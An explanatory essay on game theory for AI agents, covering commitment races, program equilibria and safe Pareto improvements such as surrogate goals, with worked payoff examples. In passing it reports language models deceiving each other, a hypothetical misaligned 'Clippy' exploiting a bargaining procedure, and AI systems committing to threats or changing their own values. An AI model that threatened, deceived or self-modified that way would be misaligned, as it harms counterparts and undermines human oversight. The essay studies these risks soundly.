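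Because programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are too brittle, a later approach has each program look for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that work of this kind, which uses a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem, achieved cooperation between programs that are not identical, though the programs remain open to some kinds of exploitation. But the most capable current systems are neural networks, and nobody can tell what one will do by reading its billions of weights, as one can with a ten-line program. *Conditional Recall* adds that the owner may change the code after the other side has inspected it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* also reviews experiments in which language models could read each other's programs, and these produced deception as well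 as cooperation.

Software may also make it easier to commit conditionally. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes this as much harder for people than committing to a single action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1 and 3, suppose I bind myself to help you whatever you do. You then get 4 by taking your 1 as well and only 3 by helping me, so you don't help. A condition like the one in the identical-text programs removes that incentive.

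*Open Problems* also distinguishes commitments that one party can make alone from those, like contracts, that need everyone's consent. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) builds the second kind into a training environment for AI agents. The agents propose a joint plan, each decides whether to commit to it, and the environment enforces the plan only if all of them commit. If any agent declines, none is bound. Rival governments would have to find someone to provide the enforcement that the software provides in the simulation.

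A third possibility is delegation. Bargainers have long sent agents with instructions that the agents cannot change, and an AI system could be such an agent, or could build a successor with fixed instructions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that some threats are credible only to the extent that no human can call them off, which gives a government that wants to be believed a reason to hand the decision to a machine. Slantchev describes the Cold War version of the problem. A warning system sensitive enough to catch every real attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a falling satellite, and if the response is fully automatic, even a tiny chance of such an error will lead to disaster sooner or later. His example of automated deterrence done completely wrong is the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build an automatic doomsday device but don't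 tell the Americans.

### Kokotajlo's commitment race

Schelling had already imagined what might happen if commitment became easy. In his society, anyone who adds "cross my heart" to an offer is absolutely bound by it, and everyone knows this. Whoever makes the first such offer wins, because the other party can only take it or leave it. Schelling then has the parties bargain by post, so an oath binds its writer when he signs the letter, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If two letters cross, the buyer may be bound to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to accept no less than $19,000, and there is no sale. He thought people who saw this danger would hesitate to sign.

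In 2019, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave the danger its present name in *The Commitment Races problem*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In a *commitment race*, each party gains by binding itself before the other does, so both may lock in incompatible demands. Kokotajlo described his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held. He first wrote that people had been thinking about the problem since at least 2016 and later corrected this to 2009, but the example of the crossed letters is more than fifty years older than that.

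His argument is about *consequentialists*, by which he means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how the present situation came about. He calls such an agent both a bully and a coward, because it will threaten anyone likely to give in and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it is worried about its reputation. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

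Kokotajlo goes beyond Schelling's letters by arguing that an agent commits "first" if its rival learns of the commitment before making its own decision, regardless of when each acts by the clock. A system switched on ten years later can still come first if its rival works out what it will demand before deciding. Thinking about the other side then becomes dangerous, since an agent may discover a commitment to which it would have to submit. Each agent would benefit if both learned more before committing, but each has a private reason to commit while it still knows little. Kokotajlo is therefore not reassured by the reply that intelligent agents would not do anything so stupid, since they may commit before they have become that intelligent.

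Kokotajlo gives the example of two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems about as capable as people across the board, that think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish bullies. They define bullying differently, and the result is all-out war. One objects to anybody who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. The two solutions often agree, but suppose there are 10 units to divide, and one AGI can use them all while the other has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is 6⅔ for the first and 3⅓ for the second. If the first AGI has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky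 solution and the second to Nash, they demand 11⅔ units in total, and each regards the other as a bully.

Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but he doubts that we can infer much about AGIs from this. An AGI may be able to commit itself just by changing its own code, others may find its commitments easier to believe, and its victims may find it harder to retaliate. It may also care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet many others as powerful as itself. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks us to imagine that she could have bound herself to carry out the threat.

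### What a commitment race is not

The word "race" can lead readers to confuse commitment races with other kinds of competition, and the term was criticized in 2026 as having misleading associations. In an arms race, each side adds to what it can do, whereas in a commitment race each side deliberately gives up an ability, such as the ability to accept less than 6 units, and nobody becomes stronger. A commitment also has no effect on a bargain if it is hidden, while a hidden missile is still useful in a war.

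A race to deploy also differs from a commitment race. If two companies hurry to release an AI system and one is a month late, it may lose customers, but the two releases do not destroy each other's value as two incompatible ultimatums do. An ordinary first-mover advantage lacks this danger too, because the second player sees the first move and accepts a smaller share rather than causing a conflict that hurts both. Schelling noted that the first commitment amounts to a first move. The danger arises when neither party knows whether the other has already committed.

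Commitment races are easy to confuse with the conflicts Fearon described. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, also posted on LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It claims that both, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state succeeds. That war would happen because the leading state could not bind itself to be generous later, whereas a commitment race happens because the parties can bind themselves and do it too soon. Readable code and reliable delegation might therefore prevent the wars Fearon described but cause the conflicts Kokotajlo described, which is a reason to be wary of recommending credible commitments as a general remedy.

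### A race for ten units

Two parties have 10 units to divide. Each can either stay unlocked or *lock*, binding itself to demand 6 and accept nothing less. If neither locks, each gets 5. If only one locks, it gets 6 and the other gets 4. If both lock, they get nothing.

| | Other side stays unlocked | Other side locks |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay unlocked** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **Lock** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

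Let *p* be the probability that the other side locks. Locking gives 6 with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 6(1 − *p*) on average. Staying unlocked is worth 5(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, which is 5 − *p*. Locking is better when 6(1 − *p*) exceeds 5 − *p*, that is, when *p* is below 0.2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each party locks 20 per cent of the time, and both lock 4 per cent of the time. Each gets 4.8 on average, compared with 5 if locking were impossible.

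Subtracting 5 from every payoff in the table gives a game that Slantchev uses to teach crisis bargaining. He also finds that each side escalates 20 per cent of the time and that disaster follows in 4 per cent of cases. He then lets one side move first and make it impossible for itself to back down. The other side sees this and gives way. In the units used here, the side that commits gets 6 instead of 4.8, and this gain is the incentive to race to commit first.

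The result depends on some strong assumptions. Locking does not itself lower a party's payoff, can't be undone, and is certain to be believed. Both parties know all the payoffs, but each must decide whether to lock before it learns what the other has done. The calculation also uses the symmetric equilibrium, although the game has two others, in which one party always locks and the other never does. Neither leads to a clash, but the parties would need some reason to agree on who gets the 6.

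The demand is fixed at 6, and larger demands make the game much more dangerous. The same calculation for other demands gives these figures for the symmetric equilibrium.

| Locked demand | Each party locks | Both lock | Average for each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

Equilibrium also requires each party to have a correct belief about the other, and two AI systems that have never met may lack one. Suppose each thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the other will lock. Locking then has an expected payoff of 5.4, against 4.9 for not locking, so both lock and get nothing, even though neither has miscalculated.

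### Would capable agents find a way out?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks that sufficiently capable agents would not end up in this position. DiGiovanni disputed this and related claims in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He reports that Yudkowsky argues partly by analogy: agents that can read each other's code can solve the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so we should suspect that bargaining has a solution too.

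One proposed solution, common on LessWrong, is to commit to accepting fair demands and refusing unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Suppose you think 5 of the 10 units is fair and the other side demands 6. If you refuse one time in six, the other side gets 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more. If you refuse slightly more often, it averages less than 5. You still usually reach agreement with someone whose idea of fairness differs a little from yours.

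DiGiovanni's answer depends on when an agent makes its choice. A strategy is optimal *ex post* if it is best given what the other side actually did, and optimal *ex ante* if it is best given what the agent believed when it chose. Conflict is always a waste ex post, since both sides could have had something better. In the game for ten units, a party does best to take 4 if it sees that the other has locked, but to lock if it has not seen this and thinks it unlikely. It could wait to find out, but it would then lose the chance to influence the other side. Very intelligent agents may therefore end up in a conflict that they all regard as a waste.

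According to DiGiovanni, the fair policy works only if the other agent has adopted the same policy or chooses its demand in response to yours. But you didn't choose your policy in response to the other agent's, because you didn't want it to exploit you, and it may have reasoned the same way. A commenter suggested that the other agent could find out whether you had committed to refuse high demands, and then ask for less. DiGiovanni replied that the agent with the high demand could say the same about you.

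He also doubts that capable agents will all arrive at the same way of bargaining. There may be a best method for factoring numbers, but the best way to bargain depends on whom one expects to meet, and agents with different histories may expect different opponents. Two agents could accept the same theory of rational choice and still model their situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. He therefore finds the analogy with the Prisoner's Dilemma unconvincing, because players in that game both want mutual cooperation and need only a way to reach it, while players in a bargaining problem want different outcomes.

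Another escape route is to be *updateless*, acting on the policy one would have wanted to choose before learning anything that weakens one's position. DiGiovanni accepts that this could protect an agent from merely foolish commitments, such as those it made because it had never heard of some other standard of fairness. But two updateless agents would each refuse to let the other's demand influence them, so they would be back in a simultaneous game of Chicken.

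Yudkowsky had also proposed a way to limit the damage when two sides disagree about what is fair. Each side starts from the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each, and then lists fallbacks it would accept, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Each step takes more from the side that concedes than from the other, so neither gains by exaggerating what is fair. Unless one side has a very skewed idea of fairness, the two lists should meet at an outcome that avoids conflict. DiGiovanni agrees that this would work if both sides took part, but imagines a case in which one would refuse. A misaligned AI, "Clippy", is confident that a human-friendly one, "Friendly", will back down. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a terrible conflict and may demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could commit not to demand more, but Clippy would then have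 to verify what Friendly would have done in a situation that never arose.

DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, because more counterparts will accept fair demands, which makes those demands less risky. He rejects only the inference from "conflict is wasteful" to "intelligent agents will avoid it". He is right, as the example of the agents who each expected a 10 per cent chance of a lock illustrates. But we cannot infer from the possibility of opponents like Clippy how often such conflicts would happen, and Yudkowsky could still be right about most encounters.

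*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, another LessWrong post, from April 2025, argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) need not rush to commit. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it simulates the other agent in enough detail to learn what that agent has committed to. Both sides can also commit to penalties proportional to the overlap between their demands. In the post's example, each side demands 51 per cent of a pie. Each has bound itself to destroy whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half a per cent of the pie for every 1 per cent by which its own share falls short of 51. If both end up with a share *x*, then *x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*), so *x* is 47. Together they lose 6 per cent of the pie, far less than they would lose in mutual destruction.

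A day after posting, the author's confidence had fallen to 75 per cent, because an agent might imagine the other accurately by accident. Three days after that, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An opponent might turn itself into something like a rock with an ultimatum attached, unable to reconsider whatever you do. The author's solution requires you to stand firm against it. But you could add an exception and yield to any opponent that became a rock before it could learn that you would yield. The exception saves you from a pointless fight, and on the author's model it encourages nobody to become a rock, since it applies only to agents that did not know about it. But if everyone adds the exception, becoming a rock in ignorance becomes advantageous, and the race resumes. The author still thought that proportional commitments could keep a small overlap from escalating, which is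 a much weaker claim than the title's.

### What needs a model

Neither concept began with a theorem. Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he hit on the idea of commitment in graduate school while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory, not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea in practice. Kokotajlo's post on commitment races contains no payoff table, and he admits that even his definition of a consequentialist is fuzzy.

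The post still adds a point that is easy to miss in the older literature. Schelling's bargainers adopt commitments one at a time, and already know what they want and roughly whom they are dealing with. An AI system might adopt a whole set of commitments early in its development, before it or its developers understand what other agents it could face. This raises new questions for developers about when the system will first be able to bind itself, what it will know by then, and whether it could put off the decision. These questions don't depend on the 4 per cent figure or on any other result. However, the basic picture of two people locking themselves into incompatible demands was available in 1956, so the newer field contributed only the additions.

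Verbal arguments are much less help in predicting how large a demand a party will choose. The game over ten units assumes a demand of 6. In the repeated bargaining model of *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), players can commit to any share between half and the whole. If they care enough about the future and a certain cost is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which nobody gains by committing to a share strictly between the two, even though such a moderate demand seems natural to expect. Other assumptions may give other answers, and a verbal argument could easily make it sound plausible that moderate demands are worthwhile or that they are not.

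A model can also show when a sensible-sounding remedy backfires. Making the clash in a commitment race less destructive can leave both parties worse off, because each locks more often. Suppose two locked parties get *c* units each instead of nothing. If *c* is below 4, locking is better whenever *p* is less than 1/(5 − *c*). When *c* is 3, each party locks half the time instead of a fifth of the time, they clash in 25 per cent of cases instead of 4 per cent, and their average falls from 4.8 units to 4.5. If *c* is above 4, locking is always better, so they clash every time and each gets *c*. Both are therefore worse off than when a clash leaves them with nothing, unless *c* is at least 4.8.

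Clippy refused Yudkowsky's procedure essentially because the other side risks less by demanding more once conflict is less frightening. If the parties had kept locking only 20 per cent of the time, the milder conflict would have helped them both. Whether a remedy works therefore depends on whether the parties change their demands in response. Researchers have designed safe Pareto improvements to deal with this difficulty.

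## Safe Pareto improvements

In the race for ten units, a milder clash left both parties worse off because each locked more often. A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) avoids this problem. The parties reduce the damage a conflict would do but commit to bargaining as though the damage were unchanged. For example, two governments might make exactly the demands they would have made if war were the alternative, then accept the result of a simulated war if talks fail.

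### An idea older than its theorems

According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a research list from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld proposed the first version of the idea in 2016 in unpublished work at CLR. Tobias Baumann made it public in a 2017 blog post and coined the term "surrogate goals". He published a second post, on the obstacles, in 2018, and CLR's 2022 review dates his work to that year.

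In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann worries about agents that threaten great harm, either to extort something or as part of an escalating conflict. He suggests that a possible victim add to its goals something "meaningless" that it had not cared about before. Suppose an AI system that protects a city also comes to hate it when anyone scatters a certain pile of gravel. An extortionist can then threaten to scatter the gravel instead of threatening the city. If the system refuses to give in and the extortionist carries out the threat, nobody gets hurt.

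In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) gave the idea its first formal model and its present name. They also generalized it from surrogate goals, which protect an agent against threats, to SPIs, which can be any suitable change to the way any number of agents bargain. A journal version came out in October 2022.

So the informal idea came before the theorems, as the defence of AI conflict theory requires, and the later authors knew this. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), a technical paper on comparing games without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach, still lists Baumann's blog post in its bibliography. But the wider concept, which researchers mostly use now, came from the formal paper. Similar practices are far older than either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda for research on SPIs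 mentions single combat, in which two champions fight so that their armies don't have to.

### The definition

To propose an ordinary Pareto improvement, you have to know what would have happened without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken. If the drivers agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, each gets 0 on average, which is much better than a crash. But if Row would otherwise have driven on while Column swerved, the coin toss leaves Row worse off by 1 on average. The drivers can't agree on the coin toss if each expects to win, or claims to for tactical reasons.

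Now suppose they agree that each will do whatever he was going to do, except that if both were going to drive on, both will swerve. In that case both get 0 instead of crashing, and the other three outcomes stay the same. Neither driver can end up worse off, whatever they were going to do, and they don't have to agree on what is fair or who would have won. The hard part is establishing what each was going to do without letting the agreement change it.

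Let *p* be a list of strategies, one for each player, and let *P* be a class of such lists. A change *f*, which turns each list *p* into a new list *f*(*p*), is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on *P* if, for every *p* in *P*, every player does at least as well under *f*(*p*) as under *p*. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) also requires that at least one player do strictly better for at least one *p*, which rules out changes that do nothing.

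The improvement is "safe" because it holds for every *p* in the class, so the players can adopt *f* before they know which *p* they will use. The coin fails this test because of one case, where Row was going to win. The definition doesn't cover strategies outside *P*, and it doesn't guarantee that the players will still choose the same *p* once they know about *f*. Most objections to SPIs come from these two limits.

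### A surrogate goal in numbers

Suppose an extortionist demands 3 units from the AI system that protects the city. The system refuses 10 per cent of the time, and the extortionist then attacks the city, which is a loss of 50 units for the system. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 50 = 7.7. If the extortionist threatens the gravel instead and everything else stays the same, the system still pays 3 units 90 per cent of the time, but an attack after a refusal damages nothing it originally valued. Its expected loss falls to 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

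The extortionist also needs a reason to prefer threatening the gravel. Suppose he would lose 2 by attacking the city and 1.9 by scattering the gravel. He expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.5 from threatening the city and 2.51 from threatening the gravel, so both sides gain. His gain is deliberately small, because if he lost much less from a refusal, he could risk demanding more.

The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a target's policy *concession-equivalent* if the target is as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate as to an equally credible threat against its original goal. If the system instead took threats against the gravel less seriously and refused half of them, the extortionist would expect 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.55 and would go back to threatening the city. A surrogate goal therefore only makes the outcome less harmful when threats are carried out, without making the agent any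 harder to extort.

The benefit also disappears if demands rise enough. If the extortionist asks for 9 and the system still gives in nine times out of ten, the system loses 8.1 on average, more than it lost when the city was at stake. At that rate of refusal, any demand above about 8.6 leaves it worse off than before.

In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann noted that the parties often can't do this calculation because they don't know each other's figures. The following year, *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) presented a model in which only the threatener knows how much carrying out either threat would harm him, for instance through damage to his reputation or the reactions of third parties. Outsiders might punish an attack on a city but ignore an attack on gravel, or they might find the attack on gravel so absurd that it ruins his credibility. If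 the system misjudges how much each threat would harm him, he may keep threatening the city, or the surrogate may change how attractive it is to make threats at all. Baumann wanted to avoid the second effect too and called this requirement "threatener-neutrality".

### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both now want the desert between them. Each can claim the desert or leave it to the other, and each can arm or stay unarmed. Here is their Demand Game with payoffs taken from Chicken, Aliceland's first.

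| | Both armed | Both unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Both claim** | −10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| **Only Aliceland claims** | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| **Only Bobbesia claims** | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| **Neither claims** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If only one country arms, it invades the other, which gives the invader 2 and its neighbour −20. Arming without claiming the desert therefore *strictly dominates* both unarmed choices, meaning that it is better whatever the neighbour does. Both countries arm, and the remaining game is Chicken.

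Each government leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts more than its own. By default, it tells the representative to do what is best for the country. The governments could instead jointly and publicly instruct both representatives to leave the armies at home and to decide as if rival claims would give each country a payoff of -10. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before, so a representative who would have claimed the desert with an army presumably claims it without one. If both claim it, each country actually gets 0 instead of going to war.

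How much the countries gain depends on how the representatives would have played. If each would have claimed one time in ten, as in the randomised equilibrium of Chicken, each country's average payoff rises from −0.1 to 0. If both would have been confident enough to claim every time, each country gains 10. If one would always have given way, nothing changes. The governments don't need to know which of these is true.

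The false payoff of −10 is essential. If the governments disarm but let the representatives use the real payoffs, claiming is better whatever the other side does (0 rather than −1 if the other side claims, 1 rather than 0 if it doesn't). Both sides therefore claim and get 0, so a country that would have had the desert to itself loses 1 by disarming.

Bobbesia needs a reason to believe that Aliceland's representative really acts on a payoff that everyone knows to be false. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, think this requires a great deal of transparency into how the representative decides. They consider such transparency unattainable when the decision-makers have a stake in the outcome. It may be more feasible with software, though it would require much better tools for inspecting neural networks than exist now.

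### Token games and outside bettors

Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore looked for SPIs that people could carry out without having to inspect anyone's reasoning. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting sea ice has made navigable. Once dominated choices are removed, each country either sends its navy or merely announces its claim. The countries agree that, before acting, each will write "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper. They then reveal the papers, and a rule they accepted in advance converts the two words into what they actually do. This writing stage is called a *token game*.

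| | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose announcement** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| **Only the first chooses navy** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Only the second chooses navy** | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **Both choose navy** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff *v* in the original game becomes 0.6*v* + 2. (The published table has −5.5 in the last row, but the formula gives −4.) Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change what the player prefers, so the countries have the same reasons to write "navy" as they had to send a navy. But every outcome is at least as good for both countries as it was in the original game.

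The extra value comes from actions that neither country would have taken by default. If one country claims the whole seaway with its navy and the other merely announces a claim to all of it, the first gets 8 and the second gets −1. The countries can produce payoffs of 5 for the first country and 2 for the second with a lottery that gives the first country this advantage two-thirds of the time and the second country the advantage the rest of the time. Anyone can check afterwards whether they did what the lottery required, so a court or a concern for reputation might hold them to it. The SPI does not rule out war, because to get −4 the countries would have to toss a coin between joint control and a naval battle.

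In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add payments and a more unusual method, in which the players sell a bet on their own conflict. Take a game of Chicken in which both drivers get 3 if both swerve and −9 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Every outcome except the crash is worth 6 in total. The drivers promise never to crash in reality. If their tokens crash, they keep the 6 units from a peaceful outcome but pay 24 to an outside bettor, so each still ends up with −9 and has the same reason to avoid a token crash.

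A bettor who expects each driver to choose the daring token one time in six will pay up to 24 × 1/36 = 2/3 for this claim. The drivers split that money whatever happens, so their expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6. The paper shows that some such arrangement exists in nearly every game that isn't purely about dividing a fixed sum. Among other things, the players must be able to transfer value without loss, the bettor must be unable to influence how they play, and the players must not learn the price beforehand and draw conclusions from it. Two armed governments might find the last two conditions hard to meet with a bettor who profits from their conflict.

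### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues look for SPIs in program games. In their example, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. If they name different slots, no meeting takes place and both players get 0. If they name the same slot, the payoffs are as follows.

| Agreed slot | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

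Each player may think the other has probably submitted a program that demands its favourite slot but gives way to an opponent that never yields. The best reply to such a program is "always my slot". If both players reason this way, both submit that reply and get 0, even though each program could read the other's code.

A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary program as its default. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate and, if so, works out what outcome the two defaults would produce. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, such as slot 3, they carry it out. In every other case, each program follows its default. Adding the same renegotiation step to both defaults in any pair can't make either player worse off, so the step is an SPI on every such pair.

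The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a grimmer example. Two agents negotiate over which values a more powerful successor will have. One demands a 50 per cent share. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, both make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then tries to seize power without a doomsday device. This outcome is a Pareto improvement, although it is still a war. Everyone else affected might have preferred an intervention that changed the demands.

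### What the theorems prove and assume

The theorems about the Demand Game and token games rest mainly on two assumptions: that removing a strictly dominated action doesn't change how the rest of the game is played, and that players treat games with the same structure the same way. For example, a representative who would have claimed the desert with an army also claims it without one. These assumptions let Oesterheld and Conitzer prove, without assigning probabilities to what representatives might do, that certain instructions leave everyone at least as well off. They also proved that finding such instructions is NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method stays fast as the games get larger.

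The first assumption is standard in game theory, though people sometimes choose dominated actions. The second can fail because the two games share only their formal structure, even though it sounds almost like a definition of consistency. A general may well be bolder in a war game than in a war, even if his superiors have told him to care equally about both.

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask the harder question of whether agents who do have probabilities and maximise their own expected payoff would choose an SPI. They first show that a player never expects to do worse by adding renegotiation to its program, if it is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The player gains if the players can agree on an improvement, and otherwise the others respond as they would have to its default program.

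This leaves the players free to insist on different improvements. The paper's main theorem addresses this problem with programs that each specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome from the overlap. Under further assumptions, each player is willing to add enough outcomes to their program's set to guarantee every player at least the payoff from that player's worst efficient outcome (an outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse). In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1 for each player, the same as they get from slot 3.

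The value of this guarantee depends on how much worse conflict would be than a player's worst efficient outcome. Suppose two states are dividing 10 units and every split is possible, so the worst efficient outcome for either is 0. The guarantee is worth 50 to each state if failing to agree means a war that leaves both with −50, but nothing if it leaves both with 0. The paper also proves that no better general guarantee is available, because a player who is optimistic enough will hold out for its favourite outcome.

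To reach this result, they assume that the players know all the payoffs, commit independently of each other, and can verify each other's programs, including what a program would have done against an opponent it never met. They also assume that a player who offers more fallback outcomes is certain that nobody will exploit the offer by becoming less accommodating. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a July 2024 summary by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, called these requirements on beliefs "mild", arguing that nobody gains by punishing an offer that makes no one worse off. A July 2026 revision softened such claims and called the assumptions arguably strong.

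A specific reason for doubt came from the researcher Lukas Finnveden, who noticed that the 2024 algorithm makes its fallback offer to any program willing to renegotiate in sets, however aggressively that program bargains. An opponent therefore has little to lose by becoming more aggressive. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), making the offer conditional on the opponent's good behaviour looks like a straightforward fix, but CLR has yet to confirm formally that it works. Its researchers also worry that agents might respond to a crude fact about one another, such as whether the other uses SPIs at all, rather than to the details that the argument relies on. The theorem is still valid if its assumptions hold, but the case for thinking that real agents would satisfy them has weakened.

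### Why these strategies and not others?

Oesterheld himself objected that the concept has a gap in its theoretical justification. The Demand Game shows only that the joint instruction is better for Aliceland than sending a representative who pursues the country's real interests, not that it is better than everything else Aliceland could do. For example, Aliceland could publicly order its representative to claim the desert whatever happens. If it expects Bobbesia to yield, it expects to get 1, and the proof gives it no reason to prefer the SPI, because the class *P* does not include that order.

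One reply is to enlarge *P* until it includes everything, which DiGiovanni and colleagues attempt by allowing any default program. An order to claim the desert is then another default, to which Aliceland can add a renegotiation step. Oesterheld has also discussed having an agent adopt a surrogate goal first and only then decide what other commitments to make, so that the surrogate goal doesn't compete with them. The drawback is that an agent that has already made its threats and demands may be too late to adopt a surrogate goal that others will accept.

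Both replies help, but neither shows that an agent who expects to win will care about improving an outcome it considers very unlikely. In the 2024 paper, such an agent adds the renegotiation step because it loses nothing by doing so. In practice, writing, disclosing and verifying the step would take resources.

### Demands that anticipate the safety net

Kovařík, a game theorist who has published with Oesterheld, objected that the usual framing is unrealistic because it treats a threat in isolation. Real agents will have known for some time that SPIs are available and may therefore make different threats and demands, the same problem that insurers call moral hazard.

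In the race for ten units, each party could lock in a demand for 6, but if both did, they clashed and got nothing. Suppose the parties adopt an SPI under which a clash gives each of them 4, the lowest payoff in any efficient outcome of that game. If each still locks 20 per cent of the time, each party's average rises from 4.8 to 4.96. But once the parties know about the SPI, they have no reason not to lock, because a clash is now no worse for them than giving way. If both always lock, each gets 4, less than the 4.8 they averaged without the SPI.

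The definition still holds, because 4 is better than the 0 they would have got from the same two locks, but *p* has changed. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) have therefore looked for conditions on how an agent chooses its demands as well as on the SPI. Under *participation independence*, the agent demands what it would have demanded if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI, so the counterpart can't lose bargaining power by taking part. *Foreknowledge independence*, a working term in CLR's agenda, is stricter in one respect, because it requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not take part.

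The race shows why the difference matters. Each party locks before it learns anything about the other, so its lock can't depend on whether the other takes part, and participation independence holds. But if a party had known that the other would refuse the SPI, it would have had to fear a clash with a payoff of 0 and might not have locked. Foreknowledge independence therefore fails, and both parties end up worse off than in a world without SPIs. This is at least a reason to want the stricter condition, though CLR considers it an open question whether agents need to satisfy it and says that the precise argument for it is unclear.

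Another danger is that some agents won't take part at all. Suppose the system that protects the city relies on its surrogate goal and starts refusing 20 per cent of demands. Against an extortionist who ignores the gravel and threatens the city anyway, it now loses 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 50 = 12.4 on average, compared with 7.7 before. Oesterheld similarly said that if he plans to hand his resources to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years, it would be a problem for that plan to change many of his decisions in the meantime.

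I think Kovařík's objection is too strong only if it means that demands must always rise. A developer might fix how its system sets demands before anyone adds a surrogate goal, or leave decisions about demands to a successor that actually has the surrogate goal. But nobody has yet shown how to train a system so that its counterparts could verify either arrangement.

### Which SPI?

Many games have more than one SPI, and the players may disagree about which to use. Two states that would otherwise go to war over some territory could hold a lottery instead. The stronger state may accept only a lottery that matches its chance of winning the war, while the weaker one insists on even odds. They must then bargain over the lottery as they would have over the territory, and if neither gives way, they fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer identified this as the *SPI selection problem*. The guarantee proved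 by DiGiovanni and colleagues solves it only in part, since it prevents outcomes worse than total surrender but the players can still disagree over anything better.

To examine how often the problem arises, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. For each game, they computed which SPIs existed under several methods and how much the best one added to the players' total payoff. Token games with payments produced SPIs far more often than the older methods did, and with far larger gains. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an SPI, because the players could use them to shift the gains from one to the other. Changing the representatives' payoffs, as in the Demand Game, tended to produce disputes that were easier to settle. Random games are a poor sample of real conflicts, so we can use these results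 to rank the methods but not to estimate how many wars or threats an SPI could make less harmful.

### The definition without the theorems

Knowing the definition of an SPI is enough to start applying it. A reader can reject the coin toss in Chicken by finding one case in which it leaves a driver worse off. They can ask whether the parties to a conflict could replace its most destructive part with something milder while leaving their demands alone. They can also notice rules that would block an SPI by accident. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a developer forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war has killed everyone who could approve, the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could allow an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached, and people can debate that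 exception without any mathematics.

The same reader can use a payoff table and some arithmetic to find that a safety net may lead the parties to demand more. This takes a model but no theorem, and the warning is probably more useful to a developer than any of the existence results.

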